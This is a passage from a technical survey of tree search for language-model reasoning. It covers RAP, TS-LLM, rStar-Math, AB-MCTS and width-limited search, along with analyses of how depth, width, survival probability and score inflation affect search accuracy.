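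Errors in the simulated states may be another cause. RAP uses the language model itself as the world model, and nothing outside the model checks its predictions during the search. If the model predicted each move correctly 98% of the time, hypothetically, it would get all twelve moves of a plan right only 78% of the time. The search might then return a plan that reaches the goal only in the model's predictions. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, point out that chess and Go have perfect world models because the rules fix what each move does, while in real problems the effects of actions are uncertain.

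RAP's success rate depended heavily on the choice of reward. These results are probably for the four-step problems, because the main figure is the same 88%. RAP solved 46% with only the action probabilities, 21% with only the goal count and 14% with only the model's own verdicts. With none of them it solved 2%, the same as a single chain, so unguided search was no better than no search, at least with so few iterations. Adding the verdicts to the other two rewards gave 91%.

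On GSM8K, LLaMA-33B gained less from the search.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 29.4% |
| Most common answer among 10 chains | 46.8% |
| RAP, 1 iteration | 40.0% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 48.6% |
| RAP, 10 iterations, combining the answers found | 51.6% |

RAP is two to five points more accurate than a vote among ten chains, but one iteration uses far more text than one chain because it generates several sub-questions at each state and answers them, some repeatedly. Action probabilities, which were very useful in Blocksworld, reduced accuracy here, where an ordinary-sounding sub-question isn't necessarily a useful one. On the first 300 problems, adding them to the confidence reward cut accuracy at ten iterations from 44.7% to 42.3%.

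The logic test used 500 PrOntoQA problems that need three to five deductions. RAP with 20 iterations gave the right answer on 94.2%, compared with 87.8% for one chain and 89.8% for the most common answer among 20 chains. Because the answers are only true or false, proof accuracy is a better measure. RAP got 78.8% of the proofs right, and the single chain got 64.8%.

### A learned value and the PUCT rule

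A few months after RAP, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, criticised ToT and RAP on two grounds. Both methods get their values by prompting a model, which works only if the model is strong and the prompt well designed. Their searches are also shallow, with maximum depths of 10 for ToT and 7 for RAP. The figure for RAP leaves out the twelve-step Blocksworld problems, although RAP did worst on those.

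TS-LLM is modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it trains its evaluator. First, a generator, in most tests the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, writes many solutions to training problems whose answers are known. Each intermediate step then gets a label based on how its solution ended. A second copy of the model learns to predict these labels, so that it can estimate how well an unfinished solution will turn out. Evaluating a state this way takes one run of the model and no rollout.

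Feng and colleagues tested the trained value against prompted ones in a breadth-first search that returned one answer.

| Generator | Evaluator | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, trained | 52.5% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.7% | 15.5% |
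| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B, trained | 74.0% | 19.1% |

A small model trained to evaluate steps beat a much stronger model prompted to do so, by a wide margin on the Game of 24. But the advantage shrank to 1.3 and 3.6 points when GPT-3.5 generated the steps. The evaluator had learned from Llama's solutions, and GPT-3.5 writes different ones. A trained evaluator's scores depend partly on the model whose solutions it learned from.

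TS-LLM also replaces UCT with PUCT, the rule AlphaZero used, which brings in the generator's own preferences:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the generator assigns to the child. The other symbols mean the same as in UCT, though c rises slowly as visits accumulate. Suppose the generator gives 13 − 9 = 4 a probability of 60%, 10 − 4 = 6 a probability of 30% and 4 + 9 = 13 a probability of 10%. With the visits and means from the first table and c = 1, the totals are 0.87, 0.74 and 0.56, so PUCT picks 13 − 9 = 4, whereas UCT picked the dead end. With probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, PUCT would pick the dead end too.

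PUCT gives an unvisited child a finite bonus. A thought with a probability of 1% has a bonus of only 0.1 after its parent has had 100 visits, so the search may never try it. This saves many calls when the generator is good, but the search misses the solution when the generator gives the right step a low probability. Wei and colleagues list c between 1 and 4, and 16 to 128 rollouts per problem, as typical settings for mathematics.

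Feng and colleagues built two searches on these parts. One runs a number of simulations from the current state, samples a child to move to, favouring those visited most, and never backtracks. The other starts every simulation from the root, so it can always change an early step, and continues until it has enough complete answers or runs out of tokens. Both pass values back up the tree from unfinished states, whereas the plain Monte Carlo search in the same experiments does so only from finished answers.

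The deepest tree had 64 levels, but each level was one token, so its full depth covered only a few dozen words. The task was to write replies that a reward model trained on human preferences would rate highly. The depth of 50 in chess endgames is more impressive because each level was a move. Both tasks used GPT-2 small, an old model with 125 million parameters. Every tree search in the table uses a trained value. The figures in brackets are average tokens per problem, except in the last column, where they are average model runs.

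| Method | Game of 24, depth 4 | Chess endgames won, depth 50 | Preference score, depth 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, always the likeliest token | 12.7% (76) | 58.1% (37) | 0.32 (58) |
| Several chains, chosen by a trained reward model | 50.6% (684) | 73.8% (782) | 1.52 (580) |
| Breadth-first | 70.9% (1,600) | 93.2% (854) | −1.07 (613) |
| Depth-first | 69.1% (962) | 71.0% (511) | −0.86 (86) |
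| Plain Monte Carlo | 69.3% (649) | 94.3% (706) | 0.16 (592) |
| AlphaZero-like, never returns | 63.3% (412) | 96.9% (797) | 2.22 (186) |
| AlphaZero-like, from the root | 71.3% (670) | 98.8% (615) | 1.93 (809) |

On the shallow Game of 24, the search order hardly affects the result, though plain Monte Carlo search uses far fewer tokens than breadth-first search. The AlphaZero-like searches do best on the deeper tasks, but in chess they beat breadth-first search by only four to six points. With a trained value, a simple search that ToT might have used won 93% of the endgames at depth 50. The poor evaluator was therefore probably a bigger obstacle to deep search than the search order, which Feng and colleagues also blamed.

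On the preference task, by contrast, breadth-first and depth-first search both scored lower than a single chain, even with the same trained value. Only the searches that passed values back from unfinished replies did clearly better. At that depth, a misleading score near the start misdirects the rest of the search unless later scores can correct it.

TS-LLM's advantage nearly disappeared on GSM8K. Breadth-first search with the trained value model scored 52.5% with 485 tokens, while choosing among several chains with the trained reward model scored 52.3% with 500. The AlphaZero-like searches scored 51.9% and 47.8%, and the second used 3,400 tokens. These counts exclude the value model's computation. Feng and colleagues report that their tree searches were less efficient in elapsed time than ten chains, although they had not optimised the code.

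### Later systems for mathematics

Feng and colleagues also trained the generator on solutions found by search. One round of this training raised its GSM8K accuracy without search from 41.4% to 47.9%. Accuracy with search rose from 51.9% to 56.5% after they retrained the value model too. Training on correct answers from ordinary sampling instead gave 47.5% without search, so search added little as a source of data in that first round.

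*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, took the same cycle much further. Over four rounds, it used Monte Carlo tree search to generate millions of solutions to 747,000 maths problems, then trained two small models on them, one to write the steps and one to score them. The search checks steps by writing them partly as code, which removes some wrong reasoning before training. Guan and colleagues report that accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 58.8% to 90.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 41.4% to 86.4% for Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 85.5%. On AIME, rStar-Math solved 8 of 15 problems on average.

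These gains combine training with search at answer time, so they don't measure what the tree alone contributes. The trees in this line of work have been fairly shallow. Microsoft's earlier system, described in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024), ran 32 rollouts per problem at a depth of five, or a depth of eight for MATH.

More recent work examines whether the visit counts are right. Suppose that in the puzzle above the generator also writes 9 + 4 = 13 as a separate child, which gets one visit and a score of 0.1, bringing the root to 12 visits. Plain UCT gives this child a total of 1.68, the highest of the four, so the search visits it again, although it has already explored the same dead end under another wording. If the two wordings shared a count of three visits, their totals would be 1.01 and 1.16, and the search would instead choose 10 − 4 = 6, which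 has a total of 1.41.

In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified setting where every inferior idea appears in m wordings. They prove that, in the long run, plain UCT loses m times as much reward to inferior ideas as a version that shares visit counts across wordings of the same idea. The proof applies in the limit of very many visits, far more than a search with a few dozen rollouts makes.

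To share counts between wordings, their program estimates them from the generator's internal representations. Each time a representation occurs, the program pairs it with a new random list of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the list from the representation. After one occurrence, the network can reproduce the list, so the average squared entry of its prediction is 1. After n occurrences with n different lists, its best prediction is the mean of those lists, and the average squared entry falls to about 1/n. The program can therefore estimate the count from the size of the prediction, and similar representations get similar counts. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, using these counts at answer time raised accuracy by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B. Using them in training as well gave gains of 5.0 and 4.4 points over standard Monte Carlo tree search.

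Formal proof is easier for the method because a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step and returns the exact state that results. The checker is the kind of perfect world model that Hu and Shu describe for chess. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) recounts that AlphaProof paired such a search with an AlphaZero-style value network. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

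*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a system that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One of its three parts is a proof search, which merges equal Lean states so that duplicates share their visits. The search uses a variant of PUCT in which the prior P for an action is the share of the generator's samples that contain it, because token probabilities penalise actions that can be worded in several ways. It can also spend part of its budget trying to disprove a goal, and drops the goal if it succeeds. When a step splits a goal into several that all need proofs, the search works on the hardest one first.

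### Prompted, simulated and learned values in a deep tree

All three ways of valuing a state can work in a tree three or four levels deep. The differences between them grow with depth, mostly because they need different amounts of information or computation at the top of the tree.

A prompted value needs no training data and takes the same amount of compute at every level. Backpropagation averages many values from lower in the tree, but like sampling a rating several times, this reduces only random errors. If a model always overrates one type of opening, more iterations only strengthen the search's preference for it. Even with a tree four levels deep, Feng and colleagues got far better results on the Game of 24 with trained values than with values prompted from GPT-3.5.

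Estimating a state's value by rollout takes more computation the further the state is from the end of the solution. A single rollout from each state along one 50-step path takes 1,225 generated steps, while a value model needs 50 runs. Rollouts are also least informative early in the solution, where guidance matters most. If the generator gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from errors, a rollout from a correct first step, with 49 steps to go, succeeds 0.6% of the time. It would take about 175 rollouts, on average, to see one success and distinguish that step from a hopeless one. With five steps to go, a rollout succeeds 59% of the time, so a handful is enough. If a world model simulates the states, its errors make the estimates even less reliable. Some systems, such as Language Agent Tree Search, avoid these errors by carrying out the actions in a real environment.

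A learned value moves the computation for rollouts into training, where it can combine evidence from thousands of problems. That made the results at depth 50 possible, but the chess endgames were a favourable case. A single chain, the starting point for the untrained search, already won 58% of them, so the training data contained plenty of wins. If the generator almost never finishes a 50-step task, nearly all the labels are failures, and the value model has little to learn from. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier found it hard to train a good value model for general reasoning. The value model may also need retraining when the generator changes, as the small gains with GPT-3.5 suggest.

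For a new task, the choice depends mainly on what the builder already has:

- With an exact check and no more than about ten steps, rollouts are the simplest option and need no training.
- With thousands of problems whose answers are known, and a generator that solves a fair share of them, a trained value is worth the effort, particularly for longer solutions.
- With neither, a prompted value will do for a shallow tree, and a deep one is a poor bet.

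Wei and colleagues suggest using roughly 20 to 30% of the computation for evaluation, whichever value the search uses. Accuracy can fall as the number of simulations grows, so some newer systems replace the selection rule at the root with Sequential Halving, which repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates.

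## Setting depth and width

Each extra level of a tree adds work, gives the search another chance to lose the right partial solution, and adds scores that may be wrong. These effects limit the usable depth in any search order. A designer can estimate them before building anything and use the same estimates to judge how much extra width would help.

### What another level costs

A full tree with branching factor b and depth d has 1 + b + b² + … + b^d nodes. With five branches per state, that is 156 nodes at depth 3, 19,531 at depth 6 and about 12.2 million at depth 10. A budget of 1,000 nodes covers only four complete levels below the root, and each tenfold increase in the budget adds about 1.4 levels.

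Pruning slows this growth, but how much depends on where the program prunes. If it keeps the best two candidates under every state, the number of states still doubles at each level. If it keeps the best five across the whole level, as a beam search does, every level after the first adds 25 candidates. Sharon points out that the tree grows in proportion to its depth only when the program prunes across a level.

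| Depth | Nodes in the full tree | Candidates scored, best two kept under each state | Candidates scored, best five kept on each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 35 | 55 |
| 6 | 19,531 | 315 | 130 |
| 10 | 12.2 million | 5,115 | 230 |
| 30 | about 10²¹ | 5.4 billion | 730 |

Even a shallow task can have a large tree. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, calculated that the tree for a Game of 24 puzzle has 3,698 states on average, although a solution takes only three equations. They also applied a rule from classical planning that discards a state if it contains no new combination of a few facts. The rule could remove 88.2% of the states, leaving about 440.

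Deeper states also have more text for the model to read, but reusing stored results keeps the added time small. When Xu and colleagues profiled their search on one exam, the model read 3.67 times as many tokens as it wrote, but reading took less than 1% as long as writing. The number of generated steps is therefore a fair measure of computing time, at least when steps are long and branches share most of their text.

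### Whether the right state survives

A beam that scores 25 candidates per level could run for hundreds of levels within its compute budget, but it may lose the solution long before that. Let q be the chance that a search holding a solvable state still holds one after the next level, which requires generating a right candidate and keeping it. If q is the same at every level, the search still holds a solvable state after d levels with probability q^d.

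| q | Depth 3 | Depth 10 | Depth 30 | Half-way depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 37% | 4% | below 0.01% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 21% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 693 |

The half-way depth is where the chance drops to 50%. It equals ln 0.5 / ln q, or roughly 0.7 / (1 − q), so halving the failure rate per level roughly doubles the half-way depth. The row for q = 0.72 is the earlier example, in which the generator proposes a right step 90% of the time and the evaluator keeps it 80% of the time. At those rates, the half-way depth is only about two levels.

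The formula assumes that levels are independent and equally hard, that only one path leads to a solution, and that the search never backtracks.

Real problems differ in difficulty. Suppose q is 0.99 on half the problems and 0.91 on the other half, averaging 0.95. At depth 30, the search succeeds on 40% of problems instead of the 21% predicted from the average, but it solves 74% of the easy half and only 6% of the hard half. Differences between the levels of a single problem lower the success rate instead. With 29 levels at 0.99 and one hard step at 0.3, the search succeeds 22% of the time, compared with 37% if every level had the average q of 0.967. A deep tree can fail because of one step, and making the easy levels more reliable then helps little.

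Several solution paths improve the odds if they fail independently. At q = 0.95 and depth 30, five independent paths give a 70% chance that at least one survives. If all five share their first 20 steps, the chance is only 35%, because losing any shared step loses all five.

How much backtracking helps depends on how often the search detects its failures. Suppose q is 0.95 and the program gets one more independent try at a level whenever it detects a failure there. If it detects every failure, q rises to 0.9975 and the half-way depth rises from 14 to 277. If it detects half of them, the half-way depth rises only to 26. The program also wastes the work it did below the wrong state before detecting the failure.

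### Why the best score is too high

A search picks the state with the highest score, which may be high because the state is good or because the evaluator overrated it. The more candidates the search compares, the more overrated the winner tends to be.

For example, suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the evaluator adds a normally distributed random error with the same standard deviation. The winner then has the following averages.

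| Candidates compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for programs that repeatedly propose changes to a system and keep the one with the best measured gain. That gain is overstated by (1 − h²) × σ × κ on average, where h² is the share of the variance in the scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For 25 candidates, κ is about 1.97, so with h² = 0.5 and σ = 0.141 the overstatement is 0.5 × 0.141 × 1.97 = 0.14. The paper credits the idea to Smith and Winkler, who called it the optimizer's curse.

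In this table the winner's true value keeps rising, so comparing more candidates still helps. The inflated score does harm when the program treats it as accurate, for instance by stopping at the first answer that scores above 0.8. It also distorts comparisons between old and new states. In a Monte Carlo search, an older state's value averages many scores, while a new state has only one, which may be extreme. A new state can therefore rank first simply because its value rests on fewer scores.

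A threshold inflates scores even with one candidate. If a change does harm of size e and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the program will sometimes measure an effect above zero and accept the change. In those cases, the error averages about 1.53e.

Comparing more candidates eventually hurts when the evaluator reliably scores some wrong candidates above the right ones. Suppose 5% of candidates are right and score 0.8, 1% are wrong but score 0.95, and the rest score low. With n candidates, the search picks a right one only if there is at least one right candidate and no wrong candidate scoring 0.95, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.94^n.

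| Candidates | At least one is right | The search picks a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 22% |
| 25 | 72% | 56% |
| 35 | 83% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 13% |

About 35 candidates work best here. Beyond that, the extra ones are mostly wrong candidates that look right. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* reports a similar slight drop in accuracy on school maths problems as simulations or depth increase.

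Scores can also be too coarse to rank candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the top mark, the program in effect picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. The reward model in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* gave scores that were nearly all close to one extreme or the other, so the search could filter out poor steps but could hardly rank the good ones.

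### Fewer, longer steps

Merging two steps into one thought removes a level from the tree, so the evaluator has one fewer decision to get wrong, but the generator must get both steps right at once.

Suppose each small step is right 60% of the time, the generator samples five candidates per level, and the evaluator keeps a right one 95% of the time when there is one. Two levels of small steps then succeed 88% of the time. Merging them into one level, where each candidate is right 36% of the time, succeeds 85% of the time. But merging works better if the evaluator keeps a right candidate less than 91% of the time.

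With a stronger generator, merging steps is nearly always better. If each small step is right 90% of the time and two are merged, at least one of five samples is right 99.98% of the time, so keeping the extra level only adds another chance for the evaluator to make a mistake. Merging all the steps turns the search into best-of-N, which may be part of why strong models gain so little from a tree.

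Xu and colleagues tested step length with Qwen3-14B on the two AIME exams. Shortening steps from 512 to 128 tokens raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.3% but more than doubled the generated text, from 33,000 to 72,000 tokens per problem. The shorter steps probably helped because the verifier reasoned at length before each verdict.

### Width-limited tree search

Monte Carlo tree search often spends its budget on the top few levels of the tree. Xu and colleagues combined its backtracking with the slow growth of a beam search. Their results with Qwen3-14B are above, in the comparison of trees with more samples.

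Their program allows at most W states on each level. Once a level has W states, the program expands only states on that level or deeper. At each step, it picks the highest-value state it can still expand and generates one next step from it. The verifier scores the new state, and the program averages that score into the value of each of the new state's ancestors, as in Monte Carlo tree search. The program puts finished answers on a separate list and stops when it has collected N of them.

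This example uses 4, 9, 10 and 13 with W = 2 and invented scores between −1 and 1. The root starts with a value of 0.

1. The program generates 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The verifier wrongly scores it 0.5, and the root's value becomes 0.25.
2. The new state has the highest value, so the program extends it with 13 − 10 = 3, leaving 3 and 13. This scores −0.8, which lowers the parent's value to −0.15 and the root's to −0.10.
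3. The root now has the highest value, so the program goes back and generates 13 − 9 = 4, which scores 0.6. The first level has two states and is full, so the root is closed for good.
4. The program extends 4, 4, 10 with 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, which scores 0.9. The second level is now full too.
5. From 4 and 6 it generates 4 × 6 = 24.

The search recovered from a bad first equation after writing one step below it, but this depended on the order of events. If step 4 had produced 4 + 4 = 8 instead, the second level would have contained two hopeless states, and the program could not have tried another equation from 4, 4 and 10. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that poor states can take up places on a level before there is enough evidence against them, and that the cap doesn't adapt.

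Without deletions, the program generates at most W × D + N steps, where D is the maximum depth. With W = 8, N = 16 and D = 10, the limit is 96 steps.

Each time the full version finishes an answer, it deletes the remaining states that share that answer's opening steps, to make room for a different approach. This raises the limit to (N + 1) × W × D + N, or 1,376 steps in the same example, but the limit still grows in proportion to depth. The program also stops early when two finished answers agree. On the AIME exams, waiting for four to agree more than doubled the tokens used and raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by less than one point.

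In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated the steps and a separate reward model scored them. The figures are averages over three sets of maths problems and one of short Python programs, with up to 16 finished answers per problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 39.6% | not reported |
| Best-of-N | 54.3% | 15,100 |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 10,400 |
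| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% | 65,100 |
| Q* | 57.7% | 48,600 |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4% | 21,300 |

Width-limited search gained eight points over best-of-N with 1.4 times as many tokens, while Monte Carlo tree search gained two points with more than four times as many. Beam search is the strongest alternative to width-limited search because it beat best-of-N with fewer tokens than any other method. As in the Qwen3-14B comparison, the token counts exclude the evaluator's work.

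Xu and colleagues also measured how deep each search went before the model had to write the rest of the answer in a single pass. On 1,000 logic puzzles, all the methods scored steps to a depth of about two on small grids. On large grids, Monte Carlo tree search reached a mean depth of 4.7, Q* 7.6 and width-limited search 10.4. These results support their explanation that the cap moves effort from the top of the tree to the later steps.

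There is also evidence that returning to earlier states helped. With Qwen3-14B on the AIME exams, 110 of the 111 solutions examined came after at least one such return. That figure may overstate the benefit, because a search that always extends the highest-valued state will often jump between branches. In 19 cases, however, the search first finished a wrong answer and then found a right one, which beam search cannot do.

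The cap therefore solves most of the compute problem, and backtracking makes it more likely that the search keeps the right state, but neither makes the scores more accurate. When Llama 3.1 8B scored its own steps, width-limited search fell from 62.4% to 45.1% and best-of-N from 54.3% to 40.2%, barely above a single chain.

### Choosing between wider and deeper

A fixed branching factor gives easy and hard states the same number of candidates. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, instead uses scores to choose whether to go wider or deeper at each step. In its method, adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), each node is a complete answer, such as a program, with a score, such as the share of tests it passes. Going wider means writing a new answer from the same prompt, and going deeper means revising an existing answer with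 the feedback it received.

At every node, the program estimates a range of likely scores for each option, including writing a new answer. It draws one random score from each range and takes the option with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, usually picks the option that looks best but sometimes picks one the search has hardly tried.

In one variant, AB-MCTS-A, the program first chooses between generating a new answer and revising an existing one. Suppose three new answers scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and two revisions scored 0.7 and 0.5. Under the paper's starting assumptions, the expected score is 0.35 for another new answer and 0.57 for another revision. The program will usually revise, but with so few results the ranges of likely scores overlap, so it will sometimes generate a new answer. The other variant, AB-MCTS-M, estimates a separate range for each existing answer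 and its revisions, and treats a new answer as another draw from the same population as the existing answers.

AB-MCTS-A tends to produce wide, shallow trees. To reach depth d, it must choose to continue d times in a row, so if it continues 60% of the time, it reaches depth 5 on 8% of its descents and depth 10 on 0.6%. When Xu and colleagues applied it to reasoning steps, it reached a mean depth of only 2.8 on the large logic grids.

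Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on programming contest problems with up to 128 calls to GPT-4o and up to 512 to DeepSeek-V3. At the largest budgets, every version of AB-MCTS solved more problems than repeated sampling or Monte Carlo tree search with five children per node. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods were about equal up to 64 calls. Both variants beat repeated sampling in two of three machine-learning competitions, and AB-MCTS-M finished slightly behind it in the third.

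The benefit seems to depend on a large budget and informative feedback. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* tested AB-MCTS-M on maths with 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per problem and only a reward model's scores as feedback. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 33% on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 43% for repeated sampling. When each node was a reasoning step instead of a whole answer, the search produced about nine finished answers in total across all 60 AIME problems, even with 30,000 tokens per problem. It kept adding branches and ran out of tokens before completing them.

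The same paper's own search avoids this by making its rules depend on the remaining budget. It multiplies the exploration bonus by the share of tokens left and adds a bonus for depth that grows as the tokens run out. It also becomes less likely to open new branches. With Qwen3-32B and 30,000 tokens per problem, it solved 35.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 30.6% for repeated sampling and 30.0% for ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The lead over repeated sampling amounts to fewer than three of the 60 problems.

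AB-MCTS mainly eases the survival problem. Every node is a complete answer, so the program can still return an earlier answer after a bad revision. AB-MCTS also uses less computation on unpromising branches, though it doesn't cap the size of the tree. It doesn't remove score inflation. On the machine-learning tasks, the program selected the answer with the highest validation score among up to 128, and that score probably overstated how well the answer would do on new data. Misaki and colleagues sensibly measured the final results on a separate test set.

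### Branching only where needed

At many points in a solution, only one next step makes sense, so generating five versions of it is wasteful. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check before each expansion. In the simpler version, the model writes one candidate step and a judge rates from 1 to 4 how unavoidable it is. If the rating is high enough, the program adds the step without branching. In the other version, the model writes several candidates, and the program branches only if fewer than half of them amount to the same step.

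In a ten-level beam search with a width of five and five proposals per state, the model normally generates 230 candidates. If the first six levels need no branching, it generates only 86, with one at each of those levels and 80 over the last four. These counts exclude the judge's calls, each of which outputs a single number.

Li added the simpler check to a ToT-style beam search and ran it on 100 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 100 competition problems (MATH).

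| Generator and judge | Problems | One chain | Full beam search | Branching only where needed | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B for both | GSM8K | 96% | 98% | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B for both | MATH | 79% | 87% | 86% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B for both | GSM8K | 68% | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B for both | MATH | 34% | 39% | 27% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B, judged by Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 68% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
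| Llama 3 8B, judged by Qwen3-32B | MATH | 34% | 39% | 36% | 40% |

With a strong model, the search kept nearly all its accuracy at about a quarter of the running time. With the weak judge on MATH, the search did worse than a single chain. Li suggests that weak judges overrate steps, so the program stops branching too soon. The paper's reported saving of 75 to 85% fits only the runs with Qwen3-32B. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, savings ranged from 40% to 81% across three search methods.

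The version that compares several candidates was less reliable. One way of grouping the candidates used more computation than the full search in four of 14 settings, because a few problems produced very long or wide trees. Li recommends the simpler check.

This method reduces the computation needed for a deep search, and fewer comparisons leave less room for score inflation. Whether it helps the correct path survive depends on the judge. When a step is truly forced, a single candidate is almost certainly right, and the evaluator has no chance to discard it. If the judge mistakes a difficult step for a forced one, the search has only one attempt at it. Huang and colleagues' method, which shrinks the search where the candidates are nearly identical, reduces this risk by generating several candidates before deciding whether to shrink it. It therefore saves less computation on each easy step,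 though it still cut the time for Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-32B on competition maths from 3,030 to 338 seconds per problem.

### Picking the numbers

The depth limit should depend on the thought size. The designer first chooses steps that the evaluator can judge, then counts how many a typical solution needs and allows a few more. If the limit is shorter than the solution, the model has to write the remaining steps without evaluation. If it is much longer, it mainly lets unproductive branches continue.

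Width is the main way to raise q. To choose it, the designer can reuse the earlier test on partial solutions and record where the evaluator ranks the best correct state on the next level. Suppose that state is in the top five 95% of the time and in the top ten 99% of the time. For a 30-level tree with five proposals per state, a beam of five scores 730 candidates and keeps the solution 21% of the time. A beam of ten scores 1,430 candidates and keeps it 74% of the time. That improvement is worth scoring about twice as many candidates, whereas adding levels to the narrow beam would make it even less likely to keep the solution.

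Extra width is wasted if the top ten states all express the same idea, so the program should merge duplicates before counting how many states it has kept.

A small test can't establish how deep a tree will work. If the right state survives one level in 48 of 50 trials, the true rate could be from about 87% to 99%, so the depth at which the right state survives half the time could be between 5 and 63. It is safer to run complete searches at two or three depths with the same token budget and compare their success rates.

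A model that scores its own steps can't be reliable enough for very long tasks. A 50% chance of getting through 50 levels requires a q of 98.6%. For the same chance over a million levels, the failure rate per level would have to be below one in a million, so the practical approach is to divide the task into small pieces and check each one separately.

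## Recognising a search that has gone too deep

Calculating survival and score inflation gives only a rough estimate of a search's usable depth, because the failure rate per level differs between problems. A search that has passed its usable depth also leaves signs in its logs. Accuracy falls as the budget rises, visits concentrate on a few branches, wrong answers get high scores, sibling states repeat one another, or most of the tokens go to the first few levels. Some of these signs have opposite causes, so it's worth testing for the cause before changing the search.

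### More search and fewer right answers

The test for the first sign is to run the same search at three or more budgets and compare accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Leonid Ugadiarov and colleagues did this with an AlphaZero-style Monte Carlo search like the one Feng and colleagues built. Llama 2 7B, tuned on each task, wrote one sentence per step, and a trained value model scored the steps. They compared this search with a version that differed mainly in how it chose the first step, using a rule called Sequential Halving instead of PUCT.

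| Task and rule at the root | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PUCT | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, Sequential Halving | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, PUCT | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24, Sequential Halving | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Each figure is an average over several settings. On GSM8K, the large budget was 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem, more than twice the medium one. The extra tokens lowered PUCT's score by three points, leaving it level with best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens. The drop on the Game of 24 is weaker evidence because it is only 1.4 points, not much more than the usual variation between settings.

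Ugadiarov and colleagues raised the width, the depth and the number of simulations together, so their experiment doesn't show that depth alone caused the damage.

### Visits piling up on a few branches

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind wrong answers and found that most visits had gone to a few actions. Larger search budgets made the imbalance worse. The program chose its next step mainly by visit count, so a branch that gained an early lead from one overly high score tended to keep it.

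A good search should spend most of its visits on the right step, so concentrated visits are not a fault in themselves. One warning sign is that, on problems the search gets wrong, the top branch's share of visits grows with the budget. Another is that the most-visited branch no longer has the highest value.

Sequential Halving gives all surviving candidates the same number of visits, which prevents a lead in visits from attracting more visits. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* illustrates this with eight candidate first steps and 24 simulations, split into three rounds of eight.

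| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The winner and the runner-up each get seven simulations, so the last comparison uses equal evidence for both. The four candidates that drop out first get only one simulation each. A correct step with an unlucky first score survives if it ranks in the top half.

The eight candidates come from a larger set sampled by the generator. The program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and takes the eight highest totals. This draws eight different candidates at random, favouring the likelier ones. After each round, the program adds each candidate's value, multiplied by the sum of 50 and the largest visit count so far, to its total. This multiplier makes value count for much more than probability. After the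 first round, a lead of 0.04 in value outweighs a sixfold advantage in probability.

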